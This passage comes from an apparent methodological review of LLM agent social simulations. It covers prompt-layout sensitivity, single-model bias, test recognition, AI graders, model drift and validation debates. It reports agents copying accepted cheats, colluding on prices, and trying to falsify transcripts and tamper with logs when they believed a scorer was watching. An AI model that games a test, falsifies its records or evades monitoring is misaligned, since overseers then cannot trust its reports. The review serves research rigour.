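In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a prompt's layout affects agents' behaviour when its meaning stays the same. Agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading that they were strategic and wanted to maximise their payoff. This description came as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. Across 30 runs per condition with GPT-5.2, changing only the layout moved the cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points. The same change moved another model's rate by 1 point.

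A gap of 76 points means one layout produced at least 76% cooperation and another at most 24%. A researcher who tested only one layout could therefore have described GPT-5.2 as mostly cooperative or mostly selfish, and could not have seen from the data that the result depended on the layout.

Ye and colleagues recommend varying such details deliberately, and more thoroughly as the claim gets stronger. A study that only suggests a hypothesis should at least show that its result does not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. One that explains why something happens should also vary the agents' memory, how they interact and how the researchers measure the outcome, and one that offers policy advice needs the most checking.

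Wording can change agents' behavior by giving them new information, which isn't a flaw in the experiment. For example, the sentence about acceptance that led more of Vaid's agents to cheat included information about how the system worked. A change of layout adds no information, so if it affects the agents' behavior, the experiment itself may be flawed.

### One model for every agent

Results from one model may not hold for another. Vaid tested how much a single accepted cheat in the record raised cheating in three OpenAI models. The rate rose by 77 percentage points to 86% for GPT-4.1, by 52 points to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and by 41 points to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

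Using one model also makes a group unusually uniform, since copies tend to make the same choices. Researchers can repeat a test with several models, one at a time, to see whether the result holds, but they need mixed groups to learn how uniformity affects it. Lee's pricing experiment did both, and most mixed markets colluded about as much as the single-model ones. Mixing models is therefore worth testing, but designers can't rely on it to prevent collusion.

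### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may behave differently if it works out that it is in an experiment. Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules of the naming game, and most of the models identified it as a coordination game. This doesn't prove that recognition changes how they play. To test that, a researcher would have to run the same task with and without the clues that make it recognizable. Disguising the task may also help. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, for example, called the choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma "green" and "brown".

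Agents that suspect they are being tested can behave badly, although the usual worry is that they will behave too well. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents knew they were in a scored test and wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. Many responded by looking for ways to falsify the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found clear interest in this among at least 20% of the agents in their data, and successful falsification, all of it small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Researchers who study capable agents should therefore keep a second log that the agents cannot access.

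### Grading by another AI model

Most teams can't read thousands of transcripts themselves, so they have language models do it. In Vaid's experiments, AI readers confirmed nearly every cheat that the revised detection program had flagged. This shows that false alarms were rare, but it doesn't reveal any cheats that both the program and the readers missed.

Grading errors can hide an effect or create one. Suppose a grader catches a share s of real cheats and wrongly flags a share f of honest work. If these rates are the same in both conditions, a true difference of D appears as (s − f)D. With s at 90% and f at 5%, a difference of 50 points shrinks to 42.5. A grader that is stricter in one condition, for example because it can see that a teammate's cheat was "accepted", is more dangerous because it could produce a difference where none exists. Vaid guarded against this by not telling the readers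 which condition an agent was in.

Graders can also confuse similar categories. The model that Wijk and colleagues used to sort messages was especially unreliable at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they combined the two categories. Having people check a random sample would reveal such problems. Sometimes a study can do without a grader. In one experiment, Vaid counted the submissions that passed the faulty test.

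### Results that age

In Anthropic's experiment, three agents translated the same program. Nearly every run with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, but most runs with Opus 4.6 did not, so neither model's results describe AI agents in general.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. Chupilkin warns that exact reruns of the market experiment may give different numbers if a provider alters a model or how it runs. Model changes can also affect a comparison within one study. Zheng and colleagues tested DeepSeek using one model identifier for the agents that interacted and another for those that didn't, and they had not recorded the exact versions. The difference between the two groups could therefore come partly from the model.

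Researchers can make their experiments easier to repeat by recording the exact model version and date, and by releasing their software so that others can run it on newer models. Fish and colleagues, for example, reran their pricing game with GPT-5.2. Models with downloadable weights are the safest choice for an exact replication, because a laboratory can keep using its saved copy even if the developer withdraws the model.

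### The debate over validating simulations

Many simulations use agents as stand-ins for people, and researchers disagree about when to trust the results. Larooij and Törnberg, who are among the leading critics, write in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) that older agent-based models drew two main complaints: the agents were too simple, and the models had little connection to real data. Language models seem to fix the first problem but may make the second worse. Nobody can trace why a model gave a particular answer, models often exaggerate stereotypes when they play members of a group, and a simulation may repeat events from the training text instead of generating new ones.

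Of the 35 papers that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, 15 relied only on subjective judgement, such as whether the agents seemed believable. They favour a standard called operational validity, which means that a model's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) refers to a "validation crisis" and compares simulated users with what real users did instead of judging how plausible they seem.

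The defenders include Anthis and colleagues (2025). They called such simulations a promising research method that could avoid much of the cost and difficulty of recruiting people, if researchers deal with problems such as bias and too little variety among the agents. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) summarises both camps and takes a middle position, arguing that researchers should use simulations only where they can rigorously support the method's validity.

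Other researchers have responded to the critics by building better tests. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes a simulated technology forum that ran 30 times, each time for 30 simulated days. The researchers compared these runs with 30 separate 30-day periods on Voat, a real site similar to Reddit. Having 30 of each makes it possible to check whether the simulation differs from Voat more than Voat varies over time, which can't be done with a single run.

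*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes validation methods as still early in their development and outlines a two-stage proposal. A simulation first has to reproduce established experimental findings and then make new predictions. The second stage is the harder test, because the established findings may have been in the model's training data.

Ye and colleagues still don't consider resemblance to the real world enough. Suppose a simulated social network splits into the same opposing camps in every run, but many agents end up in a different camp each time. The overall pattern looks stable but the process behind it is not, so the simulation is poor evidence for why real networks split. The Prisoner's Dilemma on a network had a similar weakness, since its totals resembled human results but the individual players did not behave like humans.

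These objections matter less when the research is about AI agents themselves, because a model that imitates people badly may still be the one that companies deploy. But the agents in an experiment then have to behave like deployed agents, and *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* doubts that agents in toy games do. A comparison like the one with Voat would settle this better than argument, but most of the records it needs are in the logs of companies that run agents.

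### A checklist for reading a new study

The features below matter most when a study claims to know how often something happens, or why.

- A solo baseline. Without one, readers cannot tell whether the group changed anything. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, agents that had discussed the budget changed their questionnaire answers more than agents that had the same private briefing but no discussion. The difference was about 0.92 points, added up over five personality traits on a five-point scale.
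- Equal compute. Zheng and colleagues also had agents reason alone, with as many calls to the model as the discussion groups were meant to use. This produced about three quarters of the same effect, and the rest could be chance. Much of what the paper's title attributes to social interaction may therefore come from generating a lot of text.
- Several model families, with separate results for each. An average can hide a model that never cheats.
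- Repeated runs, meaning whole groups started afresh. Four per condition is a bare minimum for a permutation test, and small effects need many more.
- Preregistration, preferably where outsiders can check the date. Vaid saved each plan in the project's own repository and has promised to release the plans with the published article. Zheng and colleagues chose the questionnaire as their main measure without registering that choice externally. Their two secondary measures met the paper's criteria in only one of the two budget scenarios.
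- Released transcripts. Shapira and colleagues published their full chat logs, so readers can check whether a person prompted what looks like an agent's own idea.
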